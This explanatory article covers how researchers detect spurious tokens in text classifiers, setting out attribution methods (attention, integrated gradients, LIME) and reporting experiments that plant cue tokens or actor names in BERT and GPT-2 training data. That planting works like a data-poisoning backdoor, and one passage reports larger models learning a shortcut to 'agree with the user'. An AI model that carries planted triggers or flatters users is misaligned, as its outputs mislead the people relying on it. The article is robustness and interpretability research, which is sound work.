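# Detecting spurious tokens in text classifiers: attribution scores, cross-dataset comparison and synonym substitution

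## What is a spurious token, and how can a program look for one?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers usually collect texts that people have already given the correct labels, called the training data. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those labels as often as possible. Developers keep a second set of labeled texts, the test data, out of training and use it to estimate how often the classifier will be right on new texts.

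The training and test sets usually come from one collection of texts, split at random, so the test set shares the training set's quirks. A collection of one kind of text, such as film reviews or restaurant reviews, is called a domain. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" to mean nearly the same thing. Environments are sources of data that share a task but differ in vocabulary, style and local biases.

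Many of the classifiers in this literature start from BERT, a language model from Google that processes text in units called tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it in two stages. In pre-training, they hid 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, they added one new output layer and trained the whole model on labelled texts for a particular task. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and splits any word outside it into pieces. Researchers who want to discuss words rejoin the pieces, so "token" here usually means a whole word.

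BERT places an extra token called CLS, short for "classification", in front of every text. It stands for no word. Each layer of the network recomputes a list of numbers for every position in the text, mixing in information from the other positions. After the last layer, the classifier turns the numbers at the CLS position into a probability for each label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that this is a bottleneck, since other positions and earlier layers hold useful information that the CLS numbers leave out. The bottleneck is convenient for finding out which words drove a prediction, because whatever a word contributes to the label has to pass through that one position.

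### Genuine and spurious tokens

Training rewards any pattern that agrees with the labels, whatever the reason. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so in a collection of film reviews his surname tends to appear with the positive label, even though the name itself contains no praise. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-counting classifier to film reviews and found "spielberg" among the words that pushed strongly towards "positive". The surname of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, pushed towards "negative" more strongly than the word "failure" did.

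In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) divide tokens into three groups. Genuine tokens causally affect the label, spurious tokens correlate with the label in the data but don't causally affect it, and the remaining tokens are neither genuine nor spurious. In the sentence "Spielberg is a good director", "good" is genuine, "Spielberg" is spurious, and "is" and "a" are neither.

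"Causally" here means only that changing the word, and nothing else in the sentence, would lead a careful reader to choose a different label. Replacing "good" with "bad" would change the label, but replacing Spielberg with another director would not. Wang and Culotta had earlier given a similar definition: a word's link to a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a "determining factor" in choosing the label. The definition concerns words and correct labels, so finding out whether a particular classifier has learned the correlation requires examining the classifier. The definition also treats a word as either spurious or genuine in every sentence where it could appear, which other researchers dispute.

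Two sentences from Wang and colleagues show how a classifier can go wrong when it learns a spurious token. One reviewer calls Spielberg a great spinner of yarns and then says that this time he failed to deliver; the classifier labels the review positive. Another sentence praises the New York subway for getting people across the city faster than the bus, and the classifier labels it negative, apparently because it learned to associate "New York Subway" with complaints. The Spielberg example is ambiguous because the sentence also contains "great", a genuine sentiment word that also pushes the prediction toward positive, and nobody can tell from the wrong label alone which of the two words caused the error.

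Some genuine tokens are specific to one domain. "Delicious" bears directly on the label of a restaurant review but rarely appears in film reviews. "Ambitious" is informative in a film review but much less so in a review of a kettle. These domain-specific genuine tokens are the main difficulty for a program that looks for spurious tokens, because they show the same pattern as "Spielberg": they are important in one dataset and absent from another.

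### What goes wrong

A spurious token does not hurt accuracy, and may even improve it, as long as new texts resemble the training texts. It causes errors when the correlation breaks. Wang and Culotta point out that if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may mark its bad reviews as positive because they contain his name. They also give a more serious example, in which names of ethnic groups can correlate with the "toxic" label in a collection of online comments because those groups are often harassed. A classifier that has learned this correlation will flag too many harmless comments as toxic just because they mention those groups.

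A spurious token can mislead a classifier even when it appears in few of the training texts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to classify them. Such a name is called a planted cue because the experimenters insert it themselves, so they know in advance that it is spurious. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the model correctly classified about 70% of negative reviews that kept their original actor, but only 33% when the "positive" actor was swapped in. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading actor.

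Grunenwald and colleagues used the same material and a smaller relative of BERT, putting Morgan Freeman's name mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. Their conventionally trained classifier was right on 87.0% of test reviews when the name agreed with the label, on 75.9% of unmodified reviews, and on 57.4% when the name suggested the wrong label. A routine test on ordinary reviews would give a figure close to 75.9% and wouldn't reveal the difference the names make. Because the experimenters chose how strong the cue would be, these results show how much harm a name can do, but not how much "Spielberg" does in an ordinary collection of reviews.

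A few counterexamples in the training data, such as bad reviews of Spielberg films, sometimes teach the classifier not to rely on a spurious token. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that models like BERT owe much of their robustness to learning from such counterexamples, and that they still fail when there are too few. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes larger models that have also learned spurious rules, like "prefer option A" and "agree with the user", which help during training and cause errors afterwards.

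### How researchers used to find such cues

When Wang and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2021, most work on the subject relied on people to suspect a cue before testing for it. Researchers listed a few likely cues from intuition, or read through a model's mistakes until they noticed a pattern.

The best-known case concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were treating the second sentence as following from the first whenever the first contained all its words. This rule correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but it wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they counted 2,158 pairs that supported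 the rule and 261 that contradicted it. They then built a test set, HANS, around this rule and two narrower versions of it. Four models, including BERT, scored well on the usual test data but mostly below 10% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong answer. Guessing would have scored 50% on those pairs.

That is strong evidence about three rules, but not about any rule that nobody thought of, and researchers have to guess again for each new task. The episode also shows that a spurious cue need not be a word. It can be the overlap between two sentences or the length of a text, and a method that scores words one at a time is not built to find either.

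Wang and Culotta automated part of the work. They had people mark a few hundred words as spurious or genuine, then trained a second classifier to sort the rest. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the manual marking, and Eshuijs and colleagues credit their method as a first step towards automatic detection. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also count it as automated discovery, but note that it needs a second dataset in which the cue is absent.

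### Four words, three steps

The method works by elimination, using a trained classifier and at least two datasets for the same task. Suppose the task is sentiment classification and the datasets are film reviews and restaurant reviews. The table shows what should happen to one word of each kind if every step works as intended.

| Word | Kind | Extraction | Cross-dataset comparison | Synonym-substitution test |
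|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | neither | drops it | | |
| good | genuine | keeps it | drops it | |
| delicious | domain-specific genuine | keeps it | keeps it | drops it |
| Spielberg | spurious | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

The program first extracts the words that matter most to the classifier. For each prediction, it computes an attribution score for every token, which measures how much that token contributed to the result. It then combines each word's scores across the whole dataset into one importance score. "The" occurs in reviews of every kind and gives the classifier almost no information, so it should score low and drop out. "Good", "delicious" and "Spielberg" should all score high.

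Counting which words occur with which labels can reveal a pattern in a dataset, but not whether a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example from MNLI, where the odds that a pair of sentences is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. A BERT model trained on MNLI may or may not use that pattern. Attribution scores are an attempt to find out by measuring how much each word influences the model's output. They can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, so if a classifier relies equally on "good" and "Spielberg", both words will get a high score.

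The program therefore compares the importance scores from the two datasets and looks for words whose scores differ greatly. "Good" is important in both film and restaurant reviews, so the program treats it as probably genuine. "Spielberg" is important in film reviews but rarely appears in restaurant reviews, so the program keeps it as a possible spurious token. This assumes that words that really express approval do so in nearly every dataset, whereas accidental associations tend to be limited to one.

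The comparison wrongly keeps "delicious" on the list of suspects because the word matters for restaurants and not for films, just as "Spielberg" matters for films and not for restaurants. Comparing plain word counts, without the extraction step, would do worse. It would also flag "film" and "waiter", even if the classifier ignores them, because each is common in one dataset and rare in the other.

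The last step is the synonym-substitution test, which Wang and colleagues call knowledge-aware perturbation. The program replaces a suspect word with words of similar meaning and measures how much the classifier's output changes. If a classifier has learned what "delicious" means, its output should stay nearly the same when "tasty" is substituted, so the program removes "delicious" from the list. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name may well change the output, because the classifier has learned to associate that particular name with praise. The program keeps words that cause a large change on the list and reports them as spurious.

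The synonym test is consistent with the definition of a genuine word as one whose replacement changes the label, because the two use different replacements. The definition allows any other word, such as "bad" for "good", and concerns the label a careful reader would give. The test allows only near-synonyms and concerns the classifier's prediction. Replacing a genuine word with its opposite should change the correct label, but replacing it with a synonym should leave the prediction unchanged.

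The first two steps narrow down the words that the program tests by substitution. Testing the whole vocabulary would take a great many substitutions, most of them on words that don't influence any prediction, and some words, such as "the", have no synonym. The test could also wrongly flag "good" as spurious. Its listed synonyms include "sound" and "decent", which differ from it in sense or strength, so a swap could change the output even though the classifier was using "good" properly. The comparison prevents this error by removing "good" before the test. However, it also removes any spurious word that matters in both datasets, so the program never tests that word.

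## How are the words that drive a prediction extracted?

Extraction starts with an attribution score for every token in every text. Wang and colleagues use attention scores because they are simple and quick to obtain, as a BERT classifier computes them anyway. They add that other attribution methods would also work. The best-defined alternative is integrated gradients, which takes more computing but gives scores with a clearer meaning.

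### Attention as a score for one word

Attention is the operation by which a layer of BERT moves information between positions in a text. For each position, the layer computes two short lists of numbers, a "query" and a "key". To update the CLS position, it multiplies the CLS query by the key of position j, number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the list's length. Call the result sⱼ. The attention score of position j is then

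aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₘ)),

where m is the number of positions in the text. The scores are always positive and add up to 1. If a text had three positions with s values of 2, 1 and 0, their attention scores would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The layer then multiplies a third list of numbers from each position, the "value", by that position's attention score and adds up the results. An attention score therefore measures how much of a position's value goes into the sum, but not what the value contains, so a position with a high score adds almost nothing if the numbers in its value are all near zero.

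The standard version of BERT runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues use only the last layer, where the classifier predicts the label from the CLS position, and average the scores over the heads. When BERT has split a word into pieces, they rejoin the pieces and add up their scores. This gives unusual words a small advantage. If attention were spread evenly over a text, a word split into three pieces would score three times as high as an unsplit word.

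These scores miss some of a word's influence. By the last layer, the numbers at the position of "good" already contain information from the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't attention to "good" alone. The CLS position also carries forward information from earlier layers that the last layer's scores don't record. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raised the same objection about the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. A word can affect an LSTM's output through the memory as well as through attention, so attention alone doesn't capture its full influence. Wang and colleagues themselves advise care, and cite work in which researchers manipulated attention scores to mislead people.

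Attention scores also don't show whether a word pushed the prediction towards "positive" or "negative". Wang and colleagues therefore take this direction from the prediction for the whole sentence. They multiply every attention score in the sentence by the probability of the predicted label, and put a minus sign in front if that label is "negative".

In an example with invented numbers, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for "Spielberg is a good director". The attention score of "good" is 0.30, so the word gets 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. BERT splits the surname into "Spiel", with an attention score of 0.15, and "berg", with 0.10. These add up to 0.25, so "Spielberg" gets 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. For a second sentence, "Spielberg made a dull film", the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.8, and the attention scores are 0.20 for "Spielberg" and 0.35 for "dull". Their signed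 scores are −0.20 × 0.8 = −0.16 and −0.35 × 0.8 = −0.28.

With two labels, the predicted label's probability is at least 0.5, so multiplying by it can at most halve a score. The sign matters far more, and it is the same for every word in the sentence. If a review calls a film dull in places but wonderful overall, and the classifier predicts "positive", "dull" gets a positive score. The method relies on such cases averaging out over many sentences.

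### From single sentences to a ranked vocabulary

The program now has one signed score for every occurrence of every word. According to Wang and colleagues' printed algorithm, it averages each word's scores and divides that average by the sum of the averages over the whole vocabulary. It then takes the logarithm of the result, because some of the values are extremely small.

Averages are unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs once, in a sentence where it happened to get a lot of attention, keeps that one high score as its average. Wang and colleagues noticed such words near the top of their lists and added a penalty for rarity:

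final score = log(share) − λ / log(1 + count),

where count is the number of times the word occurs in the dataset and λ is a number the user chooses. With natural logarithms and λ = 8, the penalty is about 11.5 for a word seen once, 3.3 for a word seen ten times, 1.7 for a word seen 100 times and 1.2 for a word seen 1,000 times.

The table shows the calculation for four words from an invented set of 5,000 film reviews, assuming that the averages for all the words in the vocabulary add up to 10.

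| Word | Count | Average score | Share | Log of share | Penalty (λ = 8) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 400 | 0.12 | 0.012 | −4.42 | 1.33 | −5.76 |
| Spielberg | 20 | 0.15 | 0.015 | −4.20 | 2.63 | −6.83 |
| the | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.94 | −7.85 |
| yarn | 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 | −3.22 | 11.54 | −14.76 |

"Yarn" has by far the highest average score, but only because it happened to score high in a single sentence, and the penalty moves it to the bottom. "Good" moves above "Spielberg" because it occurs twenty times as often.

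At λ = 8, subtracting the penalty from the logarithm is the same as dividing the original share by about 100,000 for a word seen once and by about 3 for a word seen 1,000 times. Attention scores can't exceed 1, so in practice the penalty excludes words seen only once. This is reasonable because nobody could tell from one sentence whether a classifier depends on a word in general.

Wang and colleagues publish the word lists that this step produces on real data. For SST-2, a standard set of short film-review sentences, nearly all the top words are genuine signs of sentiment, including "terrific", "impeccable", "exhilarating" and "heartfelt". For Amazon reviews of kitchen goods, the top words include "utensils", "thermometer" and the brand names Cuisinart and Pyrex, together with "Definitely" and "Recommend". The program is not designed to separate brand names from words of praise at this stage,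 so both appear in the list.

In the list for Yelp, a site where customers review restaurants and other businesses, the word "is" comes third, after "Awesome" and "Definitely", so the step doesn't reliably discard words unrelated to the label. The list also contains both "Definitely" and "definitely", so the program evidently treats capitalised and lower-case forms as different words. This splits the count between them and gives each a larger penalty than the combined word would get.

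### What the formulas leave open

Anyone who tries to program this step from the paper has to make several decisions that Wang and colleagues don't explain.

Their text and their algorithm calculate the average differently. The algorithm divides a word's summed scores by the number of times the word occurs, so it ranks words by their average score. The formula in the text divides the sum by mn, the number of positions in the dataset, where n is the number of sentences and m is the length of a sentence. Sentences differ in length, so m has no single value, but this hardly matters, because dividing every word's sum by the same number has no effect once the program converts the results to shares. The text's formula therefore ranks words by their total score. In the invented dataset above, the totals are 50 for "the", 48 for "good", 3 for "Spielberg" and 0.4 for "yarn", so "the" would come first,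 and the rarity penalty would widen its lead.

Wang and colleagues do not specify which formula they used, but it is more likely the algorithm's version. They introduced the penalty because some rare words had accidentally high scores, and rare words get high scores from averages, not from totals. They released their code, so anyone who repeats the work should first check both formulas against it.

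The logarithm causes a more serious problem, because negative numbers have no logarithm. A word that occurs mostly in sentences with a "negative" prediction, such as "dull", has a negative average. Each average is then divided by the sum of all averages, which can be positive or negative. If the sum is positive, "dull" gets a negative share and has no final score. If the sum is negative, which could happen where most predictions are negative, "dull" gets a positive share and "good" has no score. If the positive and negative averages nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the shares become very large.

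The method must extract some negative words, because the paper's diagram of it lists "bad" and "horrible" among the extracted words, and the final list of spurious tokens for SST-2 includes "recycled", which is more likely a complaint than a compliment in a film review. Yet the published top words for SST-2 are all words of praise, as one would expect if the program scored only words with positive averages.

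There are at least two obvious fixes, and they produce different rankings. One is to average a word's signed scores and then take the absolute value. The other is to take the absolute values before averaging. In the two sentences about Spielberg, his name scored 0.225 and −0.16, so the first fix gives it 0.03 and the second 0.19. A word that the classifier weights equally in good and bad reviews would score near zero under the first fix and rank high under the second. A third option is to rank the words separately for each label, which would also work for tasks with more than two labels, where a plus or minus sign can't distinguish them all.

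Wang and colleagues also don't state which λ they used for their published lists, or the base of the logarithm. The base changes the balance between the two terms. Switching from natural logarithms to base 10 divides log(share) by 2.3 and multiplies the penalty by 2.3, which has the same effect on the ranking as making λ about five times as large.

The later steps only examine words that the extraction step ranks highly, so the choice of λ can determine whether a word is examined at all. It matters most for moderately rare words, including many names. Suppose the invented dataset also contains a director who appears five times, with the same average score as Spielberg. At λ = 4 his final score is −6.4, above "the" at −7.4. At λ = 10 his score falls to −9.8, below "the" at −8.1. Finding rare cues therefore requires a small λ, which also lets more accidental words into the list.

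The penalty also depends on a word's raw count rather than the share of texts that contain it. A name that appears once in each of 0.3% of the reviews occurs 75 times in a set of 25,000 reviews and 3 times in a set of 1,000. At λ = 8, the penalty is 1.8 in the larger set and 5.8 in the smaller one, though the name is equally common in both. A value of λ that works for one dataset may therefore work poorly for a dataset of a different size.

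### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one of its inputs changes by a tiny amount. A word can't change by a tiny amount, but each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers representing it (768 in the standard version of BERT), and software can compute the gradient for each number.

The plain gradient at the actual text is a poor measure of a word's contribution, because a model's output often levels off. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds its inputs and caps the sum at 1. The inputs could represent two words of praise, either of which is enough to make the classifier certain that a review is positive. When both words are present, the inputs are (1, 1) and the output is 1. Changing either input slightly leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the output would be 0 without the two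 words. Deleting one word at a time also misses their contribution, because the remaining word keeps the output at 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this by measuring the gradient along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts at a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of the i-th input number is

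IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0, at the baseline, to 1, at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the difference between the input number and its baseline value. A token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

With (0, 0) as the baseline for the function above, the path passes through the points (α, α), where the two inputs add up to 2α. The output rises until α reaches 0.5, with a gradient of 1 for each input. After that, the output stays at 1 and both gradients are 0. Each input's average gradient over the path is therefore 0.5, and each input moves a distance of 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is how much the output rose between the baseline and the input.

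That last property, that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), is called completeness, and it holds for nearly every neural network in use. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a full accounting of the change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness also gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. If "Spielberg" has a score of 0.2, the method attributes a rise of 0.2 in the probability to that word. An attention score of 0.2 has no such interpretation. Each word also gets its own sign, so "dull" can count against a positive prediction while "wonderful" counts for it in the same sentence.

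Completeness implies a weaker property called sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the output differs too, sensitivity requires that feature to get a nonzero score. The plain gradient lacks this property, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone causes the entire rise.

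They also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for every input must get identical scores. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on how the output changes with the input. Attention scores don't, because they are intermediate results inside one particular network, and a network of a different design could compute the same function without attention.

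These requirements still allow many paths from the baseline to the input. In the example, one could raise x₁ from 0 to 1 first, then x₂. The output would reach its limit before x₂ moved, so x₁ would get a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Reversing the order would swap the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

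Averaging over all possible orders, known as the Shapley-Shubik method, would preserve that symmetry too. The method comes from economists' work on dividing the cost of a shared project. It also gives 0.5 each in the example above, but it doesn't always agree with integrated gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, since x₁ is always the smaller number along the path. Averaging over the orders gives 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the later proofs that single out integrated gradients all fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so their result depends on those assumptions.

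Computers approximate the integral with a sum. The program divides the path into m equal steps, computes the gradient at the end of each step, and takes the average. With ten steps, each input in the example gets 0.4 if the software counts the gradient as zero at the corner, where the output levels off, so the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 steps, each input gets 0.49 and the total is 0.98. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the user should increase the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Every step requires a gradient computation, whereas attention scores come from a single run of the classifier, so this method takes considerably more computation over a large dataset.

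Sundararajan and colleagues found a spurious token in one of their own applications. They trained a network to recognise what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, like "how many" for numbers. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no answer. They spotted this by reading the highlighted questions, a step that Wang and colleagues set out to automate.

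### Baselines and paths for text

The baseline affects every score because the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. If a sentiment classifier gives the baseline a 0.7 probability of being positive and a positive review 0.9, the scores of the review's words add up to only 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output at the input.

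For images, a black picture does reasonably well. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers have tried several:

- **All zeros.** Sundararajan and colleagues replace every embedding with a list of zeros. Training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings of small numbers, they argue, so zeros are the limiting case of an unimportant word. No actual text has such an embedding.
- **The mask token.** BERT's designers used this token to hide words during pre-training, so it already stands for a missing word. The classifier doesn't encounter it during fine-tuning, however.
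- **The padding token.** Programs add this token to short texts to bring them up to a common length. It marks an empty position rather than an unknown word.

Other possible baselines are the average of all embeddings and the token for unknown words. The choice can determine whether the method works. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with a planted token that determined the label. When they applied integrated gradients to the model's raw output, the planted token received the highest score in 99% of reviews with the mask token as baseline, 59% with zeros and 28% with padding.

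The path also passes through points that don't correspond to any word, such as the midpoint of the straight line between a baseline and the embedding of "good". The classifier never received such inputs in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes language. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about the Shapley-Shubik method, which mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline. They speculated that the resulting combinations, which are unlike anything in the training data, could distort the scores. Points between embeddings could have the same effect.

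Two methods change the path. Discretized integrated gradients replaces the straight line with a series of points close to the embeddings of real words, so the classifier's inputs stay closer to those it was trained on. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the baseline to its actual embedding and leaves the other words in place. The classifier therefore always receives a nearly complete sentence, but each word needs a separate path, so long texts take a lot of computation.

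### Gradient-times-input, gradient length and LIME

Gradient-times-input needs much less computation than integrated gradients. It multiplies the gradient at the actual text by the token's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. This is the same as integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and a single step. It therefore has the same weakness as the plain gradient. For example, for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), both scores are zero.

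An even simpler score, which Bastings and colleagues call Grad-L2, ignores the embedding and uses only the length of the token's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). It measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the token, but it's never negative, so it can't show which label the token favours.

With any of these methods, the user must also choose whether to examine the logit or the probability. A classifier first computes a logit for a label, which is a raw number with no upper or lower limit, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. When the classifier is very confident, the probability barely changes even if the logit is still changing.

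LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of a text, hides or deletes a random selection of words in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each word's weight in that sum is its score. Bastings and colleagues made 100, 1,000 or 3,000 copies of each text and found that 1,000 worked clearly better than 100. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, so it works with any classifier, including one whose inner workings are secret.

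In the example of two words of praise, LIME has four possible copies to learn from: both words present, either one missing, or both missing. If all four count equally, each word gets a weight of 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients. But only the copy with both words missing has an output of 0. If the random selection leaves that copy out, or it counts for very little because it differs so much from the original, the weights fall towards zero. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the general objection that nothing guarantees the altered copies get beyond the region where the output is flat.

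These definitions can produce very different scores for the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues applied four of them to a BERT classifier's prediction for an SST-2 sentence that mentions Clint Eastwood. Grad-L2 gave "Eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient-times-input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier was relying on directors' names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

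## Do attribution scores find cues known to be there?

When Grad-L2 ranks "Eastwood" first in a sentence and LIME ranks it last, nobody can tell which method is right without knowing how much the classifier relied on the name. Testing the methods therefore requires a classifier that is known to rely on a particular word. Bastings and colleagues made such classifiers by planting cues in the training data. They checked that each model had learned to use its cue, then counted how often each attribution method put the cue at the top of its ranking.

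### Planting the cue

They used three English datasets with two labels each. SST-2 sentences average about 20 tokens, and IMDB film reviews are about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. One abusive phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, whereas the label of a film review depends on its overall opinion.

The cues were invented tokens that did not occur in the original texts. In the single-token version, one token always went with label 0 and another with label 1. In the token-in-context version, those tokens determined the label only if a third invented token was also present. In the ordered-pair version, every planted text contained both tokens, and whichever came first determined the label. The last two versions imitate cues that real classifiers learn from combinations of tokens. For example, when a review contains a rating like "3 out of 10", BERT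 models trained on IMDB base their predictions mostly on the rating, although "3" alone does not indicate the label.

Each planted example was a copy of a random text with the tokens inserted at random positions and the label set according to the cue. These examples made each dataset 20% larger, so about one in six training texts contained the cue.

Two checks established that the models used the planted cue. Models trained on the planted data had to succeed on test texts where only the cue determined the label, and the least accurate of them was right on 99.7%. Models trained on the original data had to fail on the same texts, and all scored 50%, no better than guessing. The planted tokens should therefore come first in any ranking that reflects how the model works. Ordinary sentiment words could still have had some influence in texts where they agreed with the cue, but the results were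 very similar when Bastings and colleagues used test texts in which the cue always contradicted the original label.

Each method received two scores, precision at k and mean rank. Precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. If the cue is a pair and only one of its tokens is among the top two, precision for that text is 0.5. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find the whole cue. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

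### Which methods found it

The table gives precision at k for one configuration of each method. The ranges cover the datasets and, for two-token cues, both versions of the cue. The integrated gradients and LIME results are for BERT and an LSTM, with settings that did well overall. Integrated gradients used raw outputs and a mask or unknown-word baseline, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

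| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Average of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

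The simplest method, Grad-L2, did best on BERT. Its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, and its mean rank was the best possible in all nine. On the LSTM, when the cue was a pair of tokens, it usually found only one of them. Gradient-times-input found all the single-token cues in the LSTM, but fewer than half of them in BERT on two of the three datasets. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

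Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the values in a token's gradient instead of taking its length cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, because positive and negative values cancel in the average. Other researchers had used that average and found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. For integrated gradients, switching from the raw output to the probability lowered precision on the single-token cue from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.69 to 0.27 on Toxicity. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients did no better on BERT than gradient-times-input, which needs only one step.

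LIME was the most dependable method for single tokens across the two models, but it had a problem with pairs. For the token-in-context cue in IMDB reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. It often put one or both tokens at the top, but when it missed one, that token could be so far down the list that a developer who read only the top would see just half of the rule.

This test was easy in some respects. The cue always matched the label, it appeared in a sixth of the training texts, and its tokens had no other use. Methods that fail this test are unlikely to find "Spielberg", and even those that pass might miss it. Bastings and colleagues trained one model per setting and ran each experiment once, so the small differences in the table may be chance.

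The results transfer only partly to the method of Wang and colleagues, because that method averages scores over a whole dataset, which could make even a noisy method usable. Gradient-times-input put the planted token first in only 29% of SST-2 texts with BERT, but a token that comes first that often would probably still stand out in an average over thousands of texts. More importantly, the experiment did not include attention scores, which Wang and colleagues use. Bastings and colleagues left them out, citing earlier work that found them weak predictors of a model's behaviour.

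### Actor names in GPT-2

Planted actors' names resemble "Spielberg" more than invented tokens do. In their main experiments, Eshuijs and colleagues put them in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, about 0.3% (the paper also gives 0.03%, apparently a slip). When the name contradicted the review, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 33 points on average, but the drop varied a good deal with the actors. On negative reviews, inserting the "positive" actor lowered accuracy by 24 points in the model trained on Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, and by 51 points in the model trained on Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

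To find the parts of the network responsible, the experimenters ran GPT-2 on a review with a planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied one component's internal values from one run into the other to measure how much that component changed the prediction. Most of the effect passed through the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and a few attention heads in the last layers. Copying only this route from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a neutral name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11 points, a little over half of the 19.5-point drop caused by the actor's name itself.

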